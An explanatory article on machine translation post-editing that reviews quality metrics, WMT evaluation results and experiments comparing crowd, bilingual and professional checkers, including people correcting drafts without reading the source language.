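# Machine translation post-editing: can people check a translation they could not have made?

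## Post-editing and the question of who can check a translation

In machine translation post-editing, a computer program drafts a translation and a person corrects it. Translation agencies sell this service alongside ordinary human translation, usually at a lower price and with a shorter deadline, for texts such as manuals, contracts, web shops and patient leaflets. The practice is decades old and has produced unusually direct evidence on whether people can check work they could not have produced, a question that also applies outside translation.

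### From draft to publication

Every post-editing job turns a source text (the original) into a target text (its translation). Usually, software cuts the source into segments, mostly single sentences, and a machine translation system drafts a translation of each. The post-editor sees the source and the draft side by side on screen and corrects the draft. How much they correct depends on the contract. Full post-editing aims for the quality of a human translation, while light post-editing aims only for a comprehensible text, so a clumsy sentence may stay if its meaning is clear. The draft distinguishes post-editing from translating. According to ISO's *Translation services — Post-editing of machine translation output — Requirements* (2017), the post-editor handles three texts: the source, the machine output and the final version.

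A post-editor can under-edit, leaving a real error in the draft, or over-edit, changing something that was already acceptable. Over-editing mostly wastes time, but it can also introduce a new mistake.

After post-editing, a second person who knows both languages may revise the translation by comparing all of it with the source text and correcting it. In a review, the reviewer reads only the translation and judges whether it suits its purpose. Reviewers are often subject specialists, such as engineers or pharmacists, who may not know the source language. Agencies and clients use the terms "revision" and "review" loosely, and a client may pay for both steps, one, or neither. Some agencies and clients give the machine's draft to a post-editor who cannot read the source text or never sees it, which researchers call monolingual post-editing.

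### An error that reads well

Suppose a French patient leaflet contains the line *Prendre un comprimé deux heures avant le repas* ("take one tablet two hours before the meal"), and the machine translation reads "Take one tablet two hours after a meal."

Translators judge a translated sentence on fluency and accuracy. Fluency is whether it reads as well-formed, natural language, regardless of the source. Accuracy, which older papers call adequacy or fidelity, is whether it says what the source says. The invented draft is fluent but dangerously inaccurate. A translation can also convey the right meaning in poor English, as in "To take one tablet two hours before meal."

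A reader who knows only English can repair the poor sentence but sees no sign of an error in the dangerous one. It is grammatical, its tone fits a leaflet, and the instruction is plausible, since some medicines should be taken two hours after eating. A pharmacist who knows no French is slightly better off, because the timing may look odd if the drug is familiar. But the pharmacist is then comparing the leaflet with pharmacology rather than with the French text, and cannot make that comparison for a new drug.

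A bilingual non-translator, someone who reads and writes both languages but has no translation training or professional practice, knows enough to catch the error. Students learn *avant* in the first weeks of a French course. But this reader may not have the habit of checking every sentence against its source. If they read the English first, find it sensible and then glance at the French, they could easily miss the mistake.

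A professional translator, with training or long paid experience, knows no more than the bilingual about the word *avant*. But training could add a routine, such as checking numbers, negations and time words separately. A trained translator could also consider points that would not occur to the bilingual, such as whether "a meal" should be "each meal", or whether English leaflets have a set phrase for this instruction. It is not obvious whether trained people catch more errors like "after", since the error is in an easy word in an easy sentence, and only experiments can settle the question.

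### Counting errors

Comparing checkers or drafts requires a consistent way to count errors. The usual one is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which came out of an EU-funded project in 2014 and was designed for both human and machine translation. An evaluator compares the translation with its source and marks each error with a type and a severity. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes a hierarchy with seven top-level dimensions: terminology, accuracy, linguistic conventions (roughly, fluency), style, locale conventions such as date formats, audience appropriateness, and design and markup. Accuracy is divided into mistranslation, omission and addition, and mistranslation has its own subtypes, for instance false friends and machine hallucinations. Few users need the full list, so most pick a subset.

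Marking errors does not yet give a score. For that, each error type has a weight, and each severity has a multiplier. An online guide to the method gives the defaults in its chapter *Preliminary Stage*: a weight of 1 for every type, and multipliers of 0, 1, 5 and 25 for neutral, minor, major and critical errors. The penalty total is

$$P = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} n_{ij}\, w_i\, s_j$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of errors of type $i$ and severity $j$, $w_i$ is the weight of the type and $s_j$ the multiplier of the severity. The plainest version of the score, which MQM users call the raw linear score, sets the penalty against the number of words $N$ in the sample:

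$$Q = 100\left(1 - \frac{P}{N}\right)$$

Take a 500-word leaflet that contains the tablet error, a missing sentence about side effects, and a few slips of grammar.

| Error | Severity | Calculation | Points | Visible in the English alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation: "after" for *avant* | Critical | 1 × 1 × 25 | 25 | No |
| Omission: one sentence on side effects | Major | 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | No |
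| Grammar: three slips | Minor | 3 × 1 × 1 | 3 | Yes |

The total is 33 points and the score is 93.4. An evaluator who does not know French would find only the three slips and would give the leaflet a nearly perfect 99.4, although it could harm someone.

Clients can use the weights to set which kinds of error matter most. In the worked table in *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), from the same guide, two major errors in a double-weighted category take off 20 points, while ten minor errors elsewhere take off 10. The weights and multipliers are still conventions. With the defaults, twenty-five misplaced commas lower the score as much as the wrong "after". A client who wants a single critical error to fail the leaflet has to set the pass mark accordingly or add a separate rule. The MQM designers also published a calibrated score, which makes pass marks easier to read by rescaling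 the raw score so that the pass mark is the same number for every client and text type.

Small samples are a harder problem. Lommel and colleagues say a stable MQM score needs a sample of more than 200 sentences, or about 3,400 words, and that the method cannot measure quality from less than a page of about 250 words unless that is the entire text. Small samples are unreliable partly because errors cluster and partly because evaluators disagree. On a single sentence, trained linguists often differ about where an error begins and ends, what type it is and how serious it is, which Lommel and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity of language rather than to poor qualifications. These differences tend to even out over longer samples, so an MQM score for a whole document is more trustworthy than any single mark within it.

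### The drafts, from rules to language models

The difficulty of checking depends heavily on what produced the draft, and the systems have changed out of recognition within one working life.

The earliest systems were rule-based. They used dictionaries and grammar rules that linguists wrote by hand to analyse the source sentence, replace its words and rearrange them. Statistical systems instead used large collections of existing translations to estimate which phrases tend to correspond, then assembled the most probable combination. Both kinds produced clumsy text, with wrong word senses, broken agreement and phrases that were fine separately but did not fit together. According to Lommel and colleagues, statistical drafts became good enough to edit in the early 2010s. Rule-based translation has not quite died out. Machine Translate's *WMT26* (2026), which reproduces the programme of the 2026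 Conference on Machine Translation, includes a system for Northern Sámi and English built from dictionaries and translation rules.

Neural systems followed in the mid-2010s. A neural system is a single network that learns from pairs of sentences, takes in the whole source sentence and generates the translation word by word. In older drafts, muddled meaning often came with muddled English, so bad English warned the checker of errors. Neural output is far smoother, and a sentence that reads perfectly well may have dropped a clause or reversed a relation. Experiments from before about 2017 mostly used the older, clumsier output, so their results can't be assumed to apply to current drafts.

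Large language models are the present generation. They are also neural networks, but they learn from text in general, translate on request, and can handle a whole document at once and follow instructions about tone or terminology. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) subtitled their *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "The LLM Era is Here ...". A year later, dedicated neural engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below the leading large language models on every task, according to Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*. Not every language model did so well, though. In the ranking for Serbian, one anonymised online translation service finished ahead of Anthropic's Claude 4.

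Both comparisons come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where research groups and companies translate the same unseen texts and human evaluators score the results. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and human evaluation in 16 language pairs. The organisers selected difficult texts from news, social media and speech. For most pairs, the evaluators used a simplified method related to MQM, marking each error as minor or major and then scoring the passage from 0 to 100. Professional translators also translated the texts, and for 15 of the pairs their versions were ranked in the same way as the systems' translations.

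| Language pair | Best machine draft | Human translation | Rank of the human translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 87.5 | 1 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 89.2 | 1 |
| English to Czech | 88.7 | 84.5 | 3–4 |
| Czech to German | 90.7 | 82.8 | 9–12 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 70.5 | 9–11 |
| English to Chinese | 88.4 | 82.1 | 11–13 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | 9.6 | 2 |

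Scores are comparable only within a row, since each language pair had its own evaluators. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the top group in 14 of the 16 pairs, and in ten of those it equalled or beat the human translation. The human translations reached the top group in six of 15 pairs. When ISO published its post-editing standard in 2017, it stated that no system's output was equal to human translation, which is no longer true for much of the world's commercial translation. The drafts in Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania with little text for training, were largely unusable. Systems often produced Swahili instead, which someone who reads neither language could also miss.

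Kocmi and colleagues note that their human translations did not go through the rounds of correction that a sworn or published translation gets, and that evaluators' tastes may have affected the ranking. The Serbian evaluators, bilingual native speakers from a paid online platform, also made mistakes. A machine translation researcher with translation experience reviewed their work and found that they had missed some words that do not exist in Serbian and marked errors in entirely correct passages. The researcher then re-annotated 40 of the Serbian documents in nine versions. Gemini still did clearly better than the human translation on both errors and overall score, although the human version had slightly more passages of exceptionally idiomatic Serbian. Alon Lavie, a researcher who helps run WMT's evaluation task, says in the interview *AI Translation State of the Art with Tom Kocmi and Alon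 Lavie* that human evaluators miss different subsets of the errors in hard texts.

The 2026 campaign went further. WMT (2026) announced that any reference translations in its test data, which automatic scoring compares other translations against, would themselves be machine output that people had post-edited or software had selected and reviewed. *REBEAL* (2026), a study of human references in earlier WMT campaigns that used MQM, gives the reason in its subtitle: human references are no longer the best translation.

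Serious errors are still common enough in machine output to give a checker something to find. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reports 561,481 marked errors across 48 systems in the 2026 human evaluation, of which evaluators classed 49.1% as major. These figures cover weak systems as well as strong ones, so they do not give an error rate for the best drafts.

### What it means to be able to produce a translation

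"Could not have made" has at least three senses. A person may be unable to produce a translation because they don't know the language, don't know the subject, or lack practice in translating. People can easily confuse these senses when they argue about who can check a translation.

People often have some of these abilities without the others. The pharmacist in the tablet example knows the subject but not the language. A nurse who grew up speaking French at home and English at school knows both languages and the subject, but may never have translated anything. A professional translator of novels has the languages and years of practice, but might not know why it matters whether a tablet is taken before or after food. Each would struggle with a different part of producing a good English leaflet from the French, so there is no reason to expect them to be equally good at checking one.

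Even WMT's evaluators vary in these abilities. In 2025, the evaluators for Estonian and Korean were professional translators. Those for Czech included linguists, researchers and students, native in one language and highly proficient in the other, and those for Russian and Ukrainian were bilinguals from the paid platform. All of them knew both languages, so the campaign cannot show what a person without the source language would have found. It also cannot isolate the effect of translation practice, because the kind of evaluator varied with the language pair.

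The question is which missing abilities a checker can do without, for which kinds of error, and with what help. A checker who doesn't know the source language seems unable to catch the tablet error, but could still catch a misplaced comma. Help may change that. Back-translation, for instance, means translating the target text back into the source language so that someone can compare it with the original. A French-speaking doctor who knew no English might then find *après* where the leaflet had *avant*. Quality estimation software, which predicts where a translation has errors without a correct version to compare it with, might highlight the word "after". The effect of lacking translation practice is harder to predict without evidence, since the bilingual nurse can read everything the professional can.

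The answer matters to researchers who work on the oversight of AI systems, because many of their methods assume that evaluating work is easier than generating it. When developers train a language model on human preferences, people compare answers that they did not write and sometimes could not have written. Several proposals for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors rely on the same assumption. It holds for some tasks, such as sudoku, where checking a solution takes a minute but finding one may take an evening. It is less secure for translation, because the checker may not be able to read the source text, and the translation alone can look flawless. Builders of translation systems already rely on the assumption when they use models both to write translations and to judge them. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues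 (2026) have a language model write several candidate translations for each segment, then have language models compare the candidates in pairs and vote for a winner. They report a very clear improvement over scoring each candidate separately. However, the judges in both methods can read the source text, so the comparison does not show how well a judge would do without it.

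## Judging translations without correcting them: experts and untrained raters

Raters judge a translation without changing it. This makes rating a purer test of checking than post-editing, because a skilled post-editor who dislikes a sentence can translate it again. Most of the evidence comes from machine translation research, because developers need people to tell them which system is better. Some raters are professional translators, but many have been crowd workers, who do small paid tasks on an online platform and usually have no training in translation. When researchers gave both groups the same translations, their judgments differed.

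### What a rater does

The simplest task is to score one sentence at a time. Raters at the first WMT campaign, in 2006, marked each sentence out of five for accuracy and again for fluency. Fischer and Läubli (2020), in *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?*, recount that raters struggled to tell a translation that preserved "most" of the meaning from one that preserved "much" of it. From 2008 to 2016 WMT's raters instead ranked several systems' versions of the same sentence. They agreed with one another more often, but a ranking doesn't reveal whether the winner was slightly better or far better. In 2017 WMT went back to scores, now from 0 to 100. Since some raters are harsher than others, the organisers standardised each score:

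$$z = \frac{x - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $x$ is the score, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of everything rater $r$ has scored. If two raters spread their marks equally widely, a 70 from the one who averages 60 counts for more than a 70 from the one who averages 80.

A rater who gives only a score may be relying on a vague impression. With MQM and Error Span Annotation (ESA), the simplified method used for most of the 2025 results, raters also mark the words they think are wrong, so someone else can check those words against the source.

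The material raters see matters as much as the judgments they record. They may get isolated sentences or whole documents. Some read the source text, while others compare the machine's version with a human reference translation in their own language. Comparison with a reference is cheap because any careful native speaker can do it, but it penalises good translations that are worded differently. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) confirms this on German–English translations from WMT 2022, where crowd workers tended to mark down human translations that diverged from the reference and to favour literal machine output.

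### Crowd workers and professionals on the same texts

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had experts and untrained raters rate the same news translations from WMT 2020. The set covered 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, each in ten versions. Humans wrote three of the German versions and two of the English ones, and most of the rest came from leading neural systems of the time.

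Crowd workers, 276 for German and 70 for English, scored each segment once on a scale from 0 to 6, where 6 meant perfect meaning and grammar. Six professional translators per language pair used the same scale, with three scoring each segment. Six more marked errors with MQM. All raters were native speakers of the target language, and those using the 0–6 scale could scroll through the whole document with its source text. Their average scores are below, with the rank among the ten versions in brackets.

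| Version | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
| *English to German* | | |
| Human B | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) |
| Human A | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) |
| Human, paraphrased | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) |
| Highest-scoring machine | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) |
| Lowest-scoring machine | 4.85 (10) | 3.32 (10) |
| *Chinese to English* | | |
| Human A | 5.09 (2) | 4.34 (1) |
| Human B | 5.03 (7) | 4.29 (2) |
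| Highest-scoring machine | 5.11 (1) | 4.03 (3) |
| Lowest-scoring machine | 4.83 (10) | 3.89 (10) |

The professionals and the MQM raters ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The crowd did the same for the two ordinary German human translations, but gave nearly everything a score of about five. In German, the gap between the best human translation and the best machine translation was 0.20 points for the crowd and 1.21 for the professionals.

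The most informative row is the paraphrased version, an existing German translation that linguists had reworded as heavily as they could, so it was correct but far from literal. The crowd ranked it among the machine translations, while the professionals, who could see that an unexpected wording was still right, ranked it third.

WMT's own ratings were even less accurate. For Chinese–English, its crowd workers compared each version with a reference, without seeing the Chinese, and ranked the human translation last of nine. For English–German, a mixed pool of 100 researchers and translators ranked two machines above Human A and put the paraphrase last. Having some expertise in the pool was evidently not enough, though thin sampling may explain part of the result, since that campaign gathered fewer than one rating for every two segments and used different documents for different systems. Most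 of the automatic metrics that Freitag and colleagues tested agreed with the MQM ranking better than WMT's human scores did.

Translation skill may not explain the whole difference. Crowd workers and professionals also differ in pay, in how much care they take, and perhaps in how well they know the source language. A bored rater who gives everything a five produces the same flat scores as one who can't see the errors. The professionals also gave three ratings per segment while the crowd gave one, though averaging over more than a thousand segments should make that less important.

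### The parity claim of 2018

A similar weakness had led to a well-known claim two years before those ratings. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) at Microsoft reported that their neural system had reached human parity on Chinese–English news. They considered two definitions of parity. Under the first, a machine has reached parity if a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent in quality to a human's. Under the second, which they adopted, it has reached parity if the scores of human and machine translations on a test set show no statistically significant difference. They had bilingual crowd workers score single sentences in random order, and found no such difference.

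Under the second definition, weak raters make parity easier to reach. A test will show no difference if the two sets of translations are equally good or if the raters can't see how they differ.

Two groups repeated the comparison that year, and each found a different fault. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, used professional translators as raters. According to Fischer and Läubli, the professionals rated the human translations significantly higher even when they saw only isolated sentences. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, varied how much text the raters saw. Their raters compared human and machine versions for accuracy and fluency, and preferred the human one more strongly when they read entire documents.

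Showing raters whole documents helps because some errors appear only across sentences. If the machine gives a product three different names in one article, each sentence may be flawless, and even an expert who rates the sentences one by one in random order will not see the inconsistency. A later paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020), traces the mistaken reliance on crowd workers to studies of older systems, whose errors were easier to see.

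### Ten translators and a shuffled document

Professional translators may prefer human translation overall and still be unreliable at spotting particular errors. Fischer and Läubli tested this with ten in-house translators at a multinational insurance company. For each German text, an outside professional and a neural system both produced a translation into English, French or Italian. The researchers had trained the system partly on the company's translations and terminology.

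The researchers then mixed the two versions so that about half the segments in each file were human translations and half were machine translations. They told the translators that all the segments came from a machine, so that they would examine each one rather than guess its source. In 90 minutes, each translator worked through up to 150 segments, correcting mistakes but not style, and flagging any segment with wrong terminology, an omission or a typographical error. In the table, the first number in each cell is for human segments and the second is for machine segments. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

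| Segments with | German–English | German–French | German–Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong terminology | 8 / 15 | 27 / 39 | 18 / 19 |
| Omission | 1 / 5 | 14 / 12 | 4 / 1 |
| Typographical error | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 8 / 6 |
| Any correction | 20 / 37* | 67 / 90* | 65 / 50 |
| *Segments rated* | 150 / 150 | 237 / 238 | 244 / 248 |

For all three types of error, the professionals flagged human and machine translations at similar rates. Across all language pairs, they found omissions in 19 of 631 human segments and 18 of 636 machine segments. Nobody seems to have noticed that some of the translations were human, and one translator complained that the neural system had "overcorrected" in a segment that a person had translated.

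This limits what one can say about expertise, though less than it first appears. The flags record only the errors that translators noticed, and nobody had independently listed the errors actually present. Similar counts could therefore mean similar quality, or that the raters overlooked more errors in one kind of segment than in the other. Some translators also labelled wrong pronouns and verb forms as terminology errors. The counts are small too, so a difference of five omissions against one could easily be chance.

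More importantly, mistranslation was not on the list. In Freitag and colleagues' English–German ratings, machine translations lost 4.3 times as many points as human ones to mistranslation, but only 1.3 times as many to omission. The bottom row of the Fischer and Läubli results is a better guide because it covers errors of any type that the translators could correct. In English and French, they corrected significantly more machine segments than human ones, so they were evidently noticing something outside the three categories. In Italian, they corrected more human segments, but the difference was not significant.

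### Why a smooth mistake gets through

Accuracy errors also tend to be more serious than fluency errors. In the same English–German ratings, professionals classed 24% of accuracy errors as major, but less than 2% of fluency errors. As with the tablet error, a translation with the wrong meaning can still read well, so an untrained rater who judges by fluency can easily miss the error. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them", a fluent phrase with the wrong meaning.

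Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, tested how such errors affect trust. They showed 89 adults in the United States five translations of news passages by systems from WMT 2016. After each one, participants rated how much they trusted the translation and the system, then saw a human translation and could revise their ratings. Everyone got the same three good translations first. The fourth was good for one group, clumsy for another, and fluent but wrong for the third. The fifth was good for everyone.

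The clumsy translation cut average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31, but trust recovered fully after the next good example. The wrong translation lowered trust by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw no bad translation. Seeing a correct human translation made no difference to average trust in the wrong one, which was 3.00 before and 3.11 afterwards.

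This was a pilot with a single example of each kind of error. The clumsy example was so clumsy that half of the otherwise attentive readers misunderstood it, so readers may have been penalising it for being useless rather than badly written. Martindale and Carpuat also never checked whether people had understood the human translation, so some may not have realised that the earlier translation had misled them. The readers also had nothing to lose by being misled.

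In a larger experiment that fixed some of these problems, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (*Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, 2025) recruited 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington. The visitors had to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item, using her messages and English translations that the researchers had prepared with language models. They judged each translation and then picked which of two pictures showed the place she meant. One message, *Pisé letras y señales de muchos idiomas*, means "I stepped on letters and signs in many languages". The English translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

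The 36 visitors who reported high proficiency in Spanish could detect every type of error. The 353 with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not wrong meanings, and the errors that mattered led them to choose the wrong picture. The 63 with no Spanish did not reliably notice even clumsy English such as "a bristle instrument", although native English speakers had caught it when the researchers tested their materials. That result may be partly because the group was small. Xiao and colleagues think these visitors relied on the translations because they had no method for judging them, not because they were confident in them. After a wrong translation had led them to a wrong answer, more participants tried comparing the two texts, but this did not help those without good Spanish.

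Nothing suggests that the 36 proficient visitors were trained translators. A good knowledge of both languages seems to be enough to judge one short, simple sentence at a time. A little knowledge of the source language did not keep people from being misled by a fluent error, so when an agency describes a checker as "bilingual", it matters how well that person knows the source language.

### How far experts agree

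Professional raters notice more than crowd workers, but they differ in what they notice. Among Freitag and colleagues' six MQM raters for Chinese–English, the most lenient gave an average of 3.50 penalty points per segment and the harshest 6.27. For English–German the range was narrower, from 1.69 to 2.45. One English–German rater often marked phrases as awkward, and another hardly ever did.

These differences largely even out over a long sample. Professionals using the 0–6 scale and those using MQM ranked the systems in almost the same order, although the two methods' scores for individual segments had a correlation of only about 0.5. Freitag and colleagues estimated that getting a ranking close to that of their full data, with an expected rank correlation of at least 0.9, would take 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

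At WMT 2025, each rater completed one identical task so that the organisers could compare them. Kocmi and colleagues report correlations between raters from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and professionals did not consistently agree more than other raters. The three Egyptian Arabic raters were bilinguals from a paid online platform. For Icelandic, five translators with between 3 and 25 years' experience reached 0.69. For Japanese and Chinese, about 40 professional translators or linguists per language reached only 0.28 and 0.23.

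High agreement may reflect differences between the translations more than the raters' ability. The Egyptian Arabic versions scored anywhere from 0.9 to 78.5, so raters could tell the best from the worst without training, whereas the Chinese versions all scored between 70 and 89. In Serbian, which has two alphabets, raters heavily penalised some translations for using the wrong one, without looking for other errors. They still disagreed on the size of the penalty, scoring such passages anywhere from 10 to 90.

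### Can experts still tell the best machines from people?

In 2020, professionals ranked every human translation first. The 2025 results were more mixed across the 15 language pairs with a human translation. The human version reached the top group in five of the six pairs that professional translators or linguists rated, and in one of the nine that other raters, mostly paid bilinguals and university annotators, assessed.

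That looks like Freitag and colleagues' result again, but the language pairs differed in translation agency and machine quality as well as in the kind of rater. Professionals clearly preferred the human version in Estonian and Icelandic, which are small languages with less text for training machines.

Results also varied among the six language pairs that professionals rated. The human translation alone ranked first into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, and from Japanese into Chinese. Into Korean, it shared the top group with two machines. From English into Chinese, the professionals ranked ten systems above it. So expert raters can still tell many human translations from the best machine drafts, but they no longer always think the human one is better.

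WMT planned no independent human translations for its 2026 campaign, so the campaign cannot settle the question. WMT did plan to change the rating method by having people compare several translations of the same text. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) used a similar method for English–Russian, where each rater saw eight versions of a segment together, one human and seven from top systems. Seeing alternatives probably makes checking easier. If seven versions have "before the meal" and one has "after", even a tired rater is likely to check the source again. A post-editor normally has only one draft, so there are no differences between versions to prompt that check.

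*Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes an AI evaluator that marks errors as well as expert raters do, at about a twentieth of the cost.

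## Correcting a draft without reading the source language

A rater only has to judge a translation, but a monolingual post-editor also has to correct it, without being able to read the original or without being shown it. Monolingual post-editing appeals to organisations with many people who write the target language well and few who read the source, such as a software company with a busy user forum or a relief agency sorting text messages after a disaster.

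Researchers have tested whether people can correct a draft without reading the source in two ways. Some recruited editors who did not know the source language, while others withheld the source text from editors who knew at least a little of the language. The second group's task is somewhat easier, because a German translator who sees an odd German phrase can often guess the English phrase it came from. The drafts in all these experiments came from rule-based or statistical systems.

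### Clues in the draft

Grammar is the most obvious clue. If an adjective has the wrong ending, the editor can see the mistake and usually knows what the ending should be. Editors can also check whether a sentence fits the sentences around it and what they know about the world or the subject.

In *On the correctness of machine translation*, Koponen and Salmi (2015) recorded where such clues were enough. They gave 48 Finnish translation students machine drafts of two English newspaper articles, one about telephones and one about a newly discovered insect, and asked them to produce fluent Finnish without seeing the English. Some drafts came from Google's statistical system and the others from a rule-based system.

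| English original | Finnish draft, put into English | Students who got the meaning right |
|---|---|---|
| The spider was "quite common" | "common" in the plural | 11 of 12 |
| Give the insects "a proper name", a Latin one | "a proper noun", a Latin one | 10 of 11 |
| Climate change may not be "responsible for Britain's new inhabitants" | "accountable to Britain's inhabitants" | 1 of 12 |
| When people get "unlimited cheap or free calls" | "when people are called" | 0 of 12 |
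| "A decade and a half" | "quite a decade" | 0 of 11 |

In the first two rows, a reader can notice the error and work out the correction from the draft alone. Species have Latin names, so a student who reads about a Latin "proper noun" for an insect knows what the writer meant. The climate sentence also looks wrong, but nothing in it helps a reader recover the original meaning. Six of the twelve students marked it unintelligible, and in one student's correction the scientist doubted that Britain's inhabitants were responsible for climate change.

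The last two errors are worse. In the telephone sentence, the students could see that something was missing later on, because the draft never named what "does not increase". But none of them changed "people are called", which fits an article about telephones. Nine of the 11 students edited the sentence with "quite a decade", for example by deleting "quite a", which left a fluent phrase that was wrong by five years.

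Koponen and Salmi found that missing words, wrong words and idioms were generally the hardest errors to correct, and wrong word forms the easiest. The sentences that almost nobody got right were also longer and had more errors, averaging 24 words and 7.6 errors, compared with 13 words and 2.6 errors for those that almost everybody got right.

Across both articles, the students got the meaning right in 49.8% of the 1,036 sentences they edited. This excludes the 331 times a student gave up on a sentence as unintelligible. Of all 1,444 student versions, edited or not, about 40% had the right meaning, up from a quarter of the sentences in the raw drafts. When students edited a sentence whose meaning was wrong, they corrected it 40% of the time, but they also introduced an error in meaning in 22% of their edits to sentences whose meaning was already right.

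An editor can find some clues outside the draft. If the original is on screen, even an editor who can't read Arabic script can compare its punctuation, and sometimes its numbers, with the draft's. Software can offer alternative translations of a phrase, or draw lines, called word alignments, between the source words and their translations. In *Machine Translation and Monolingual Postediting*, Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2014) found that these lines could help editors who knew no Russian correct translations from it. Their system sometimes moved a word out of the quotation marks or brackets that had enclosed it in the original, and an editor could follow the line to see where the word belonged and put it back.

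### Ten students and eight news stories

In *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, Koehn (2010) recruited ten University of Edinburgh students who knew neither Arabic nor Chinese. Each corrected English drafts of eight short news stories, four from each language. For half the stories, the students had only a statistical system's draft and the original text. For the other half, software also listed alternative translations of each phrase and suggested ways to finish a sentence.

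Koehn's judges, who were not bilingual, compared each sentence with a professional translation and passed it only if it was fluent and had the same meaning in context. They also judged three other professional translations of each story in the same way.

| Sentences judged correct | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the draft only | 35% | 26% |
| Students with the draft and suggestions | 34% | 30% |
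| Professional translators | 61% | 66% |

Averaged over both kinds of help, the students got 35% of the Arabic sentences and 28% of the Chinese sentences right. The standard was harsh, as the same judges failed more than a third of the professionals' sentences. All three judges who saw the headline "Heavy Rains Plague Western India Leaving 43 Dead" rejected it, apparently because the reference had "Torrential Rains Hit Western India, 43 People Dead". Compared with the professionals, the students got somewhat more than half as many sentences right from Arabic and somewhat less than half as many from Chinese.

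Individual scores varied widely around the average. The best student got 50% right in both languages, while another got only 12% of the Chinese sentences right. On Arabic, three students scored between 48% and 50%, about the same as the weakest of the three professionals, who scored 49%. Koehn concluded that someone who writes well and understands the subject may do as well as a professional translator. The evidence for that is thin, because each score could be off by about ten points in either direction, and only the best student came near the professionals on Chinese.

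Results also depended on the story. With only the draft, the students got 45% of one Arabic politics story right, close to the professionals' 50%. On a report about arrests and a suspicious car in Britain, the students got 10% right and the professionals 60%. Koehn suspected that subject knowledge made the difference, but did not test what the students knew. The car story's draft also had the lowest automatic quality score of the four Arabic drafts, so the students may have done badly because the draft was poor.

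Names were particularly difficult. The name Johndroe had been written in Chinese characters and then translated by the machine as "Strong Zhuo", and students wrote "Strong Zhuo" or "Qiang Zhuo". They could tell that the name was odd but had no way to recover the original. Students could sometimes work out how people and events were related. One draft muddled a sentence saying that a match against Colombia would probably be the last of the tournament for the United States and its goalkeeper. One student recovered this meaning, while another wrote that the match would be the final performance of both teams.

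The professionals could read the source but still made some errors. One wrote that 243 centimetres of rain had fallen on Mumbai over two days, when the correct figure was 243 millimetres. Some students got the figure wrong too. The sentence is good English, but 243 centimetres is nearly eight feet of rain, so a reader who knew no Chinese might have caught the mistake. The professional could also have checked the unit in the original.

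### An editor as judge

In a larger study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Schwartz and colleagues had eight native English speakers correct a statistical system's translations of 3,003 Russian news sentences, the whole Russian–English test set of the 2014 WMT campaign. The editors saw the Russian and the word alignments but had no dictionary or search engine. Seven knew no Russian, and the eighth remembered a little from two semesters at university.

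An English speaker using the reference translations judged 63.8% of the edited sentences correct. Individual editors' rates ranged from 44.8% to 72.0%, and the editor who knew some Russian ranked sixth, at 56.3%. The judge ignored misspelled names, so these figures are not comparable with Koehn's.

WMT's translators had translated many of the Russian articles from English. Several editors said they could tell which ones, because those were easier. Schwartz later split the results by original language and found that the judge had passed 71% of the sentences first written in English but only 57% of those first written in Russian. A Russian translation of an English article may keep English word order, which the machine then carries back into English. Results for a Russian newspaper would probably be closer to the lower figure.

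The judge was also one of the eight editors, the one who scored 72.0%. Two bilingual judges then divided that editor's 950 sentences between them and assessed each against both the Russian and the reference. Their verdicts show how well a person without Russian can judge a translation, even with a correct version at hand.

| Bilingual judge's verdict | Sentences | Passed by the English-only judge |
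|---|---|---|
| Better than the reference | 27 | 23 (85%) |
| Full meaning | 572 | 493 (86%) |
| Most of the meaning | 235 | 146 (62%) |
| Major misunderstanding, or many small mistakes | 93 | 21 (23%) |
| Very little of the meaning | 21 | 1 (5%) |
| No sense at all | 2 | 0 |

The bilingual judges found 93 sentences with either a major misunderstanding of the Russian or many small mistakes. The English-only judge had passed 21 of these (23%) and had failed 83 other sentences that conveyed the full meaning or improved on the reference. Comparing a translation with a reference therefore could not replace comparing it with the source. Still, only 22 of the 684 sentences that the English-only judge passed fell into the bottom three groups. A pass was fairly reliable because most of the sentences were good.

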